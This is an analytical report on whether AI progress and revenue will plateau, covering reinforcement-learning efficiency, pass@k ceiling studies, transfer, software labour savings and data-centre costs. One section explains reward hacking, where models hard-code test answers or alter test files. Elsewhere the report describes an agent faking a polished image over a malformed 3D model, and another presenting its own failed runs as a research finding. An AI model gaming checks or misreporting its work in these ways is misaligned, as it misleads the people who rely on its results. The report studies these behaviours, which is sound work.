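A pass-or-fail result yields at most one bit of information, and only when the model passes half the time. At a 10% pass rate the average attempt yields 0.47 bits, and at 1% it yields 0.08. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that learning per unit of compute is the number of samples per unit of compute multiplied by the information in each sample, and that reinforcement learning does poorly on both for most of a training run.

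Ord himself gives several of the reasons to treat these figures with caution. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a poor guide to what it does learn. Partial credit can carry more than one bit. A bit that records whether a model completed a job may also be far more useful than the bits that specify the wording of a hasty online comment.

Inefficient reinforcement learning would not by itself cause a plateau. If it always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for the same gain, progress would start later but could then continue at the usual rate. Progress would slow only if this disadvantage kept growing, which could happen as tasks get longer. Suppose the tokens per attempt rise in step with METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days. Attempts would then get nearly seven times longer each year while training compute grows fivefold, so the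 number of attempts a developer could run on the longest tasks would shrink by about a quarter a year. Graded intermediate steps, models that take less compute to run and a larger share of compute for reinforcement learning would all reduce the disadvantage.

### The base model as a ceiling

The claim that training only draws out existing ability became prominent in 2025 through a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It relies on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

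pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k shows roughly which problems are within the model's reach at all.

Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it can solve in many attempts. For example, a base model might solve half the problems on a test 20% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, accuracy on a single attempt rises from 11% to 40%. But with nine attempts per problem, the base model solves slightly more problems than the trained model, and with 256 it solves nearly all of them while the trained model solves only half.

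Yue and colleagues looked for this pattern in openly available models. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion against versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, using six tests that ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. They repeated the comparison on programming tasks and on mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov read the same curves and put the crossover between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

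In two tests, nearly every problem the trained model solved was one its starting model had also solved. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest (AIME), a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a run of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20. The starting model had missed only one of those 20.

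Lucky guesses could produce such a result in mathematics. Answers in that contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model would benefit from this more than a trained one because its answers vary more. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers on the hardest problems, and in most cases found at least one valid solution from each model. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

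The most worrying part of the study is how coverage changed during training. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss of coverage may have less to do with reinforcement learning itself than with the small training set. In the same data, accuracy on the 2,000 training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150 and 450, while accuracy on new problems rose by only about three points. The later steps seem to have fitted the model to the training problems, and a larger, more varied set might have reduced coverage less. Coverage also didn't fall on every benchmark. On MATH-500, all six training algorithms that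 Yue and colleagues compared finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, though all the scores were near 97%, which left little room for a difference. The finding that the base model could already have produced the trained model's reasoning is based on answers to only two problems.

Nesov cites a different kind of evidence. Researchers used 1,000 worked examples to bring models that already followed instructions to about the level of models trained by reinforcement learning. If 1,000 examples are enough, most of the ability was probably already there. Nesov was pessimistic because a base model's success rate on many important tasks is still modest at 400 attempts, and a trained model that could never exceed that rate would be badly limited.

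But a ceiling on this measure may be far above the trained model's current score. In the table, the trained model solves 28% of new problems on one attempt, while the base model can solve 69% with 256 attempts, so perfect elicitation would still more than double the score. That gain would be valuable because outside a test there is often no way to tell which of 256 answers is right, so customers need a model that succeeds on the first attempt.

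### Coverage in the 2026 experiments

Later work has mostly found the same pattern, but has also shown that it doesn't always hold. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, as in the Tsinghua study, training raised accuracy on one attempt but lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics.

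On the planning puzzle BoxNet, however, where the Qwen base model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised its accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage at 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues relate this to *ProRL*, a 2025 study which reported that prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve. In both studies, the large gains came mostly on tasks where the base model had done badly. The training data also mattered, since adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics reversed the direction of the change in coverage on one programming test.

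Cheng and colleagues sorted both models' solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, an average of 2.66 against 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a much faster binary search.

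Sixteen samples are too few to establish that this is invention, although it looks like it. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen coverage at any fixed number of attempts. If a model goes from using a strategy once in 100,000 attempts to once in 100, repeated attempts will routinely solve a problem that looked impossible, and it hardly matters to users whether the strategy was new.

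The losses may be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces them to problems the base model solves only occasionally, where training makes the model settle on one approach and lose the rare one that worked. The paper proposes a correction that protects those solutions, but does not claim the correction leads to new ones.

Cai and colleagues tried to expand the range of problems that models can solve. They gave each of five models 256 attempts per problem to find the problems it could barely solve or not solve at all. In each of three rounds, they took 20 of these problems, showed the model worked solutions from a teacher, and then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

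So very little outside help can restart a stalled loop. But the new ideas came from the teacher, so the result does not fully refute the ceiling. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to copy from, though they can hire human experts. Their systems can also use tools and get feedback from them over many steps, which the models in these experiments did not do.

The results suggest that the ceiling is a common outcome of short training runs on small models with narrow data, but they don't show that the method itself is limited. They also don't show that leading developers' far longer runs produce new abilities, because those developers don't publish large-k comparisons of their models before and after training.

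### What the scaling curves predict

If reinforcement learning had a ceiling, it should appear as a bend when researchers plot a model's score against the compute spent on this stage of training. A 2025 paper by Khatri and colleagues, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves. As Cheng and colleagues give it, the formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

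where C is the compute spent, R₀ the score at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. With B equal to 1, a model reaches 90% of its possible gain at nine times C_mid and 99% at 99 times. Researchers who see no ceiling yet use a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

The two formulas are nearly indistinguishable over the range where people usually fit them. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of their runs, then trained to step 350, almost twice the compute, to see which predicted better. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off on several tests and in its average score. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were much less reliable for programming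 and planning. A smooth curve in the subject a developer trains on therefore gives little assurance that progress will continue in other subjects.

A ceiling of this kind also applies only to one base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning correlates with the base model's error in predicting text at between −0.93 and −0.99, so lower error goes with a higher score. A better base model therefore starts a new and higher curve. This supports the sceptics in one respect, because progress then depends on continued improvement in pre-training, which needs its own compute and text. But a curve that flattens within one training run is not evidence that the next model will flatten at the same level.

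The leading developers have spent far more than any of these experiments cost, but the evidence about their results is indirect. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark charts from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from training with those from thinking time, the compute a model uses while it answers. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking time typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase would take nearly six years. He argues that developers could make such increases at first only because they started from a very low base, and that most further gains will have to come from longer and costlier answers.

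Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord's ratio comes from one company's charts, so using it to predict the date of a plateau would be rash.

### Transfer to work without an answer key

Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds despite its inefficiency because it develops deep ability in a narrow range of tasks. He points to the game-playing systems of the 2010s, which reached superhuman strength at Go but could not have played noughts and crosses. Pre-training, by contrast, exposed models to thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted, so a better score on one topic usually meant improvement on others. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he hypothesises that this link will weaken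 as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Where and What to Reward?*. Each training run started from the same Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters and used the same procedure on 5,000 prompts. They varied only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. Some runs used an automatic check against a known answer. Others used a reward model, a second AI model trained on human preferences to score whole responses without ever seeing a correct answer. They then tested every version on mathematics, code and open-ended requests, with another AI model judging the open-ended answers.

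| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mostly science questions, automatic check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| The same questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
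| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone produced 45% of the best improvement on AlpacaEval and 71% of the best on Arena-Hard, which contradicts the strict claim that gains do not leave the checkable domain. But more training of this kind did not supply the rest of the improvement. A model from another group, trained with automatic checks on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Part of the transfer may also be less impressive than it looks, because a base model has had little practice at answering requests, and almost any training that teaches it to give an orderly answer could raise its score.

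The bottom row is harder for the sceptics to explain. Training on chat, with no answer key, brought nearly the whole gain in mathematics and code as well. Two smaller reward models gave similar results, although they came from the same family and had learned from the same preference data. A reward model of this sort lets developers train on work that no program can mark. Written rubrics are another way to do this. An expert lists what a good answer must contain, and a model marks each item, which breaks a vague judgement into narrower ones.

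Chat is very different from running a research project. Chat tasks have no answer key, but they still give fast feedback because a judge can read and assess a reply in seconds. The experiment does not show what happens when nobody can tell for months whether the work was good.

Cheng and colleagues found that transfer was also unpredictable. Both of their models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks the same training data moved Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions. They offer a simple mathematical model of why. In it, a base model has a fixed set of strategies, and training keeps only those that the most relevant training problems favour, in their original proportions. The chance of choosing a suitable strategy on a new task is then

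P(favoured and suitable) / P(favoured)

with both probabilities taken from the base model. Imagine a model that uses exhaustive search half the time, algebra 30% of the time and rough estimation 20%, and suppose training favours the first two. On a new task that needs algebra, its chance of choosing well rises from 30% to 37.5%. On a task that needs estimation it drops from 20% to zero. The real process is surely messier, and a model with a fixed set of strategies cannot by construction show new ones appearing. It does explain how one training run can help with some unfamiliar work and harm other work.

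The most recent result supports the same conclusion. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (November 2026) describes cases in which models reason validly and score highly in training but learn strategies that do not generalize. It finds that some strategies, such as deriving a result step by step, extend to harder problems more easily than others. According to the paper, higher training accuracy would not fix this unless training also encouraged different strategies.

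The evidence as of 2026 suggests that training on checkable tasks produces some general ability, though less than training directly on the other work would, and nobody can yet predict where it will appear. The first step in the plateau argument is weaker than its supporters need, because developers can also train on tasks that are not checkable. That step is strongest for long projects with slow or disputed results, where neither automatic checks nor quick human preferences give much guidance. All of these experiments used small models and modest budgets, so they are better evidence of how the training works than of how far it can go.

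### Passing the check without doing the task

Training on checkable tasks reinforces any output that passes the check, whether or not it solves the task. A model can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, or it may alter the test files if it has access to them. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 1% of attempts and passes the tests with a trick in another 3%. Three quarters of the passing attempts are then tricks, and each gets the same positive advantage as a real solution. Training makes the trick common, and the reward rises as it would if the model were learning to program.

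Tests that catch ordinary mistakes may be too weak for training, because training is in effect a search for anything that passes them. Reward models have a different weakness, since they may prefer long or neatly formatted answers. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the models trained with a reward model did write longer answers. But chat training still scored higher than mathematics training, by 77.0 to 62.8, on a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting. That gap is almost as large as the original one, so style does not account for most of the result.

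Gaming can inflate scores on checkable tasks, and so hide a slowdown, if a benchmark has the same weaknesses as the training checks. It also limits how far rubrics and reward models can extend training to tasks that are hard to check, because a grader that gives high scores too easily will stop being useful as the model improves.

### Evidence that would settle it

The decisive test of whether reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model already has would compare a leading developer's model before and after that training. The test would use problems that can't be solved by guessing, allow thousands of attempts at each, and have experts read the solutions. If long training on varied problems failed to increase the share of problems solved at least once, and this held for several successive base models, the method would look like little more than a way to elicit existing ability.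 Scaling curves that kept levelling off at the same point from one base model to the next would also support that conclusion.

To detect a limit on transfer, evaluators would need a different test. They could choose work that developers had left out of training, such as research plans that experts judge without knowing who wrote them, or business forecasts that can be checked a year later. If scores in mathematics and code rose over several generations of models while results on this other work stayed flat, that would be strong evidence that the gains are narrow. It would also be strong evidence if models kept scoring higher on a rubric while independent experts saw no improvement.

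Evidence from leading models does not yet show whether training on checkable tasks produces general ability. METR found that models had weak judgement, and Epoch AI found that they fell short when it tried them on its own work, but both findings are compatible with steady improvement from a low start. OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks do show a trend, but its researchers may have given the models mainly tasks whose results were easy to check.

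## How much paid work AI can take over if it stays narrow

If AI's gains stay mostly within checkable tasks, how soon revenue growth stalls depends on how much automating those tasks is worth. Software development is the best place to start measuring that value because it uses generative AI more intensively than any other field.

A rough ceiling on what AI sellers could earn in a year from one occupation is

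revenue ceiling = W × s × c

where W is the occupation's total wages, s is the share of its labour that AI saves, and c is the share of that saving the sellers can charge for.

The United States had 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025, with an average wage of $148,100, according to officeblues.pages.dev, a website that republishes official wage data. Their wages came to about $250 billion a year. The website's median wage, $135,980, matches the figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collects the data. The same calculation for May 2024, using figures from *Software Developers salary* on bls-wages.pages.dev, gives $239 billion, so the total grew 4.5% in a year.

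Developers hold 1.07% of American jobs and earn about 2.3% of American wages. The wage share is based partly on the average wage across all jobs, which is $69,770 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

### Why faster coding saves less labour than it seems

The labour saved is usually much smaller than the share of tasks AI can do. Imagine that writing code takes half of a developer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Deciding what to build, reviewing the code and releasing it take as long as before, so each job still takes 55% of the original time. If p is the share of time that AI affects and k is how many times faster that part becomes, then

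overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

In this example, the developer completes 1.8 times as much work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the figure could not exceed two.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains after each stage of production. They followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and used Microsoft records and public traces to date each developer's first use of three generations of AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

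| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of AI's output from the stage before and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. At zero, AI output and human effort would be useful only in fixed proportions. Above one, enough of either could make up for a shortage of the other. If the two count equally, one stage of such a model looks like this:

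output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is what AI supplies and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling X raises output by 21%, and tripling it raises output by 24%. Unless people also do more, no amount of AI can raise output by more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration. Losses then accumulate from one stage to the next.

A count of releases may understate the gain, because developers can put any number of improvements into one release. The study also relies mainly on public code, and many companies write software only for their own use. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap between the number of new apps and their use in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The data could not show whether the extra apps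 were poor or users had not yet found them.

The share of code that AI writes is an especially poor guide to its economic effect. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

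### A company that set out to double its output

Results from inside one company are more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit developers' use of AI tools.

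Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as use accumulated.

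The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the effect is less certain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12% and could have been chance. Companies with a lot of old software should therefore probably expect less than 1.46.

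As the formulas predict, code review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It responded by automating much of the checking. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to 21%.

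This response weakens the bottleneck argument, because a firm can also hand the slow step to AI. It is unclear whether the firm can do so safely. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests quality did not suddenly fall, but faults that take longer to appear would not show up in that measure.

If each developer produces g times as much, the same amount of software needs 1/g of the labour, so the labour saving s is 1 − 1/g. The 30% rise in releases implies a saving of 23%, He and colleagues' preferred estimate implies 32%, and the full 2.09-fold rise at their company implies 52%.

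### What sellers could charge

The same company's spending offers rare evidence of how much of the value of AI's work goes to the seller. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An average American developer earns about $12,300 a month, so 46% more output would be worth about $5,700 at that wage. Anthropic was therefore charging about 15% of the value of the extra output. This estimate is rough because the company may pay different wages and also used other AI tools.

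Nine months earlier, the company had spent $42 per developer. Spending then rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Customers will therefore pay far more than they did in 2025, but they appear to get less for each extra dollar.

Competition could keep sellers' share of the value low. The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that in the long run the price must settle somewhere between the seller's cost and the customer's return, and several companies now sell models of roughly equal ability. He compares AI with mobile data, where traffic grew by several orders of magnitude and annual revenue reached a trillion dollars, but companies other than the network operators captured the value. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they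 pay for it, so sellers are leaving a lot of value uncollected, at least among consumers.

The table applies three possible shares to the $250 billion wage bill. Its last row assumes much more automation than either study found.

| Labour saved | Seller charges 15% of the saving | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | $9 billion | $17 billion | $29 billion |
| 32% | $12 billion | $24 billion | $39 billion |
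| 52% | $20 billion | $39 billion | $65 billion |
| 90% | $34 billion | $67 billion | $112 billion |

These are yearly figures for American wages alone. If we assume that benefits and payroll taxes add 40%, and that the world's developers together cost three times as much as America's, every figure rises 4.2-fold. The middle estimate goes from $24 billion to about $100 billion, within a range of $36 billion to $470 billion.

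The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* puts capital expenditure by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at roughly $700 billion in 2026. On these assumptions, even automating nearly all of today's software work could not sustain that level of spending.

Customers might buy much more software if it became cheaper, whereas the table assumes that they buy the same amount and keep the saving. If they bought all the extra output at today's labour cost, the ceiling would rise in proportion to output per developer, which is 46% in the 32% row. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of developers and testers will grow by 10% from 2025 to 2035, which suggests that it expects demand to more than offset any savings. The flat use of new apps is evidence against such growth in demand, at least for consumer software.

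### Checkable work outside software

Software testing is the most closely related occupation. Testers' median wage is $104,300, so every 100,000 of them earn about $10 billion a year. If AI saves 32% of that labour and sellers charge 30% of the saving, as in the table's middle assumptions, sellers could collect about $1 billion a year.

Bookkeeping, payroll and claims processing also produce records that people can check against rules. Five million such workers on the average American wage would earn $349 billion in total, and the sellers' revenue would be $33 billion. This example is deliberately generous, because clerical workers usually earn less than the average. Few other checkable occupations add as much as software does, because it takes about 3.6 million workers on the average wage to match the wage bill of 1.7 million developers.

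Wages across all American jobs total about $11 trillion, so the same percentages would give about $1 trillion a year. Much of the $11 trillion pays for physical work that software cannot do. Still, the gap between $24 billion and $1 trillion shows how much the revenue argument depends on whether AI stays narrow.

Evans offers the best recent support for the narrow reading. He attributes the shortage of computing capacity in the first half of 2026 to sudden success in "really just one use case, software development", which he calls a pretty small field. He also doubts that customers can show a return on much of the new usage. If no other use has similar success, growth should slow once developers have the tools they want.

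But the same observation can support the opposite conclusion. One small field used up the industry's capacity, and Evans points out that a consumer use with hundreds of millions of daily users would be more than today's infrastructure could handle at any price. He does not claim to know which use will grow next, or when.

There are signs of demand from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. OpenAI has an interest in that finding. The budgets also pay freelancers, so they show demand for people who work with AI but are weak evidence of how much AI itself can earn.

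Evidence about ability is stronger. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the American government's catalogue of occupations. They found steady improvement across a broad range of tasks, and little sign that ability was jumping on a few kinds of task and staying low on the rest, as it should if AI were advancing narrowly. Their sample leaves out work that a language model could not attempt in text, so the result doesn't apply to all paid work, but it does cover a lot besides programming.

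### Complete freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a harder test because an AI agent has to deliver a whole piece of commissioned work. It includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as animation, architecture, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

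The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was launched in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, less than a year after the launch. Scale Labs' leaderboard still has Fable 5 in first place and lists no score for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1.

Some of this sixfold rise came from a better setup. The spending limit per project went up from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents also worked with a second AI agent that criticised each draft. A customer could make the same changes, so the result is still just as relevant to automation, but the models themselves improved less than their scores did.

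Most of these projects have no cheap and reliable check. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models. The judge then put GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the figure from human evaluators. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Someone had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this.

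Rising scores on freelance projects are evidence that AI is not strictly narrow. But AI is still far from replacing freelancers. Fable 5 failed on 84% of the projects, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or waiting months for a result.

If every Fable 5 attempt used its full $150 limit, a client who gave it every project would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, including the cost of failed attempts. The professionals charged about $630 on average. Real costs would be lower because most attempts stay within the limit, but someone would still have to pick out the acceptable results. Clients could do much better by giving the agent only the kinds of project it usually completes. Early successes clustered in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

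### Misreading adoption and test scores

A common argument for a plateau is that 95% of organisations saw no return from AI. The Business Times attributes the figure to a July 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which it says found that these organisations had no measurable positive return after six months. On that wording, the figure covers only what organisations could measure in that time. A firm whose developers produce more code would count among the 95% if the code had not yet raised sales or cut costs.

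A result from July 2025 also came too early to include the longer-term effects of tools like Claude Code. Developers at He and colleagues' company started using Claude Code around the middle of 2025, and by April 2026 AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests. The developers' average gain was 1.55-fold after six months of use and 1.99-fold after nine. The July result supports the modest claim that most organisations were slow to turn AI into measurable returns, but it cannot show that AI was unable to do the work.

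Slow adoption can still help cause a plateau. Investors need revenue by a certain date, and if companies take years to reorganise around AI, funding could run short even though the technology is broadly capable. That delay could end as companies adapted, whereas a limit on what AI can do would last until somebody found a better method. Adoption figures alone cannot distinguish the two. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, for instance, but a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as one who automates half of a job.

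Test scores can also overstate how much work AI can take over. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of digital work. They expect AI to become more useful as its scores on these tests rise, but warn that a high score would not mean AI could replace a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

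A score may also not show whether any of the work is good enough to use. In an earlier round of Epoch AI's trials on its own work, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, yet people would have had to reject or revise every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

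AI saves much more labour on a task once its work no longer needs correction. Epoch AI dropped basic charts from the test and partly automated them in daily work because Fable 5.1 had become good enough at them. Revenue from a kind of work could therefore stay low for years while scores climb, then grow quickly once the results become reliable. Progress could also level off just before the results become reliable, and the scores up to then would look much the same.

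## Whether AI revenue can pay for the next round of chips

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, largely in data centres and the chips inside them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely for 2027. Because chips and buildings earn money for several years, AI revenue is best compared with the yearly amount needed to repay their cost over their working lives, pay for running them and give investors a return, rather than with a single year's investment.

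### The yearly cost of a trillion dollars of data centres

A company that buys an asset for K dollars, uses it for n years and needs a return of r a year must earn

yearly charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

which is also the formula for a fixed mortgage payment. For a $100 chip that lasts five years, with a required return of 10%, the charge is $26.38 a year. In the first year, $10 of that is the return on $100, and the other $16.38 repays part of the price. The return then shrinks as the unpaid balance falls, and the balance reaches zero at the end of the fifth year.

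Alphabet's spending suggests a realistic way to divide $1 trillion between computing equipment and data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. The calculation below assumes 20 years for buildings, three to six years for chips, and a 10% return on both. Chips rarely wear out in three years, but they can stop being worth running by then if newer ones do the same work with much less power.

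Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes debt deals for Anthropic's chips and data centres that work out at about $45 billion per gigawatt of capacity, so $1 trillion would buy about 22 gigawatts. If electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour and cooling adds a quarter to the amount used, powering all of it at full capacity for a year would cost $19 billion. Staff, repairs and other expenses might bring annual running costs to $50 billion.

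A developer such as Anthropic rents compute from the companies that own it, and its revenue must also cover salaries, sales and other costs. According to Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026), compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. At that share, customers must pay developers $1.72 for every dollar that reaches the owners of the compute.

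| Chip life | Yearly charge for chips | Buildings, power and operation | Revenue that compute owners need | Revenue that AI sellers need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $260 billion | $90 billion | $350 billion | $610 billion |
| 4 years | $210 billion | $90 billion | $300 billion | $510 billion |
| 5 years | $170 billion | $90 billion | $260 billion | $450 billion |
| 6 years | $150 billion | $90 billion | $240 billion | $410 billion |

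Halving the life of the chips raises the required revenue by nearly half rather than doubling it, because the buildings and the electricity cost the same and investors get their money back sooner.

Actual contracts imply almost the same annual cost as the formula. Anthropic's lenders committed $34.5 billion for about one gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs), on a five-year lease at an average interest rate of about 6%. They also lent $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, at 7.75% interest at one site. If rent repays the chip debt in five years and the building debt in ten, a gigawatt costs about $9.8 billion a year before power, and $1 trillion of such projects costs $216 billion a year. The formula gives $213 billion on the same basis. The lenders accept less than the formula's 10% return, which lowers the annual cost, but the buildings have to be paid off in half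 the time the formula assumes, which raises it.

These figures cover a single year of purchases. If the companies spend another $1 trillion the following year, the charge for the new equipment comes on top of the first. After three such years, compute owners would need to earn about $720 billion a year if chips last six years, or nearly $1.1 trillion if they last three.

The figures in the table's last column are probably too high as a target for AI sales alone, because the cloud companies also use their equipment for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $78.7 billion, of which $27.6 billion was outside its cloud division, AWS.

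### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI sales are growing so fast that most reports use the run rate, which is current monthly or quarterly revenue scaled up to a full year. It measures the current pace of sales rather than money already earned.

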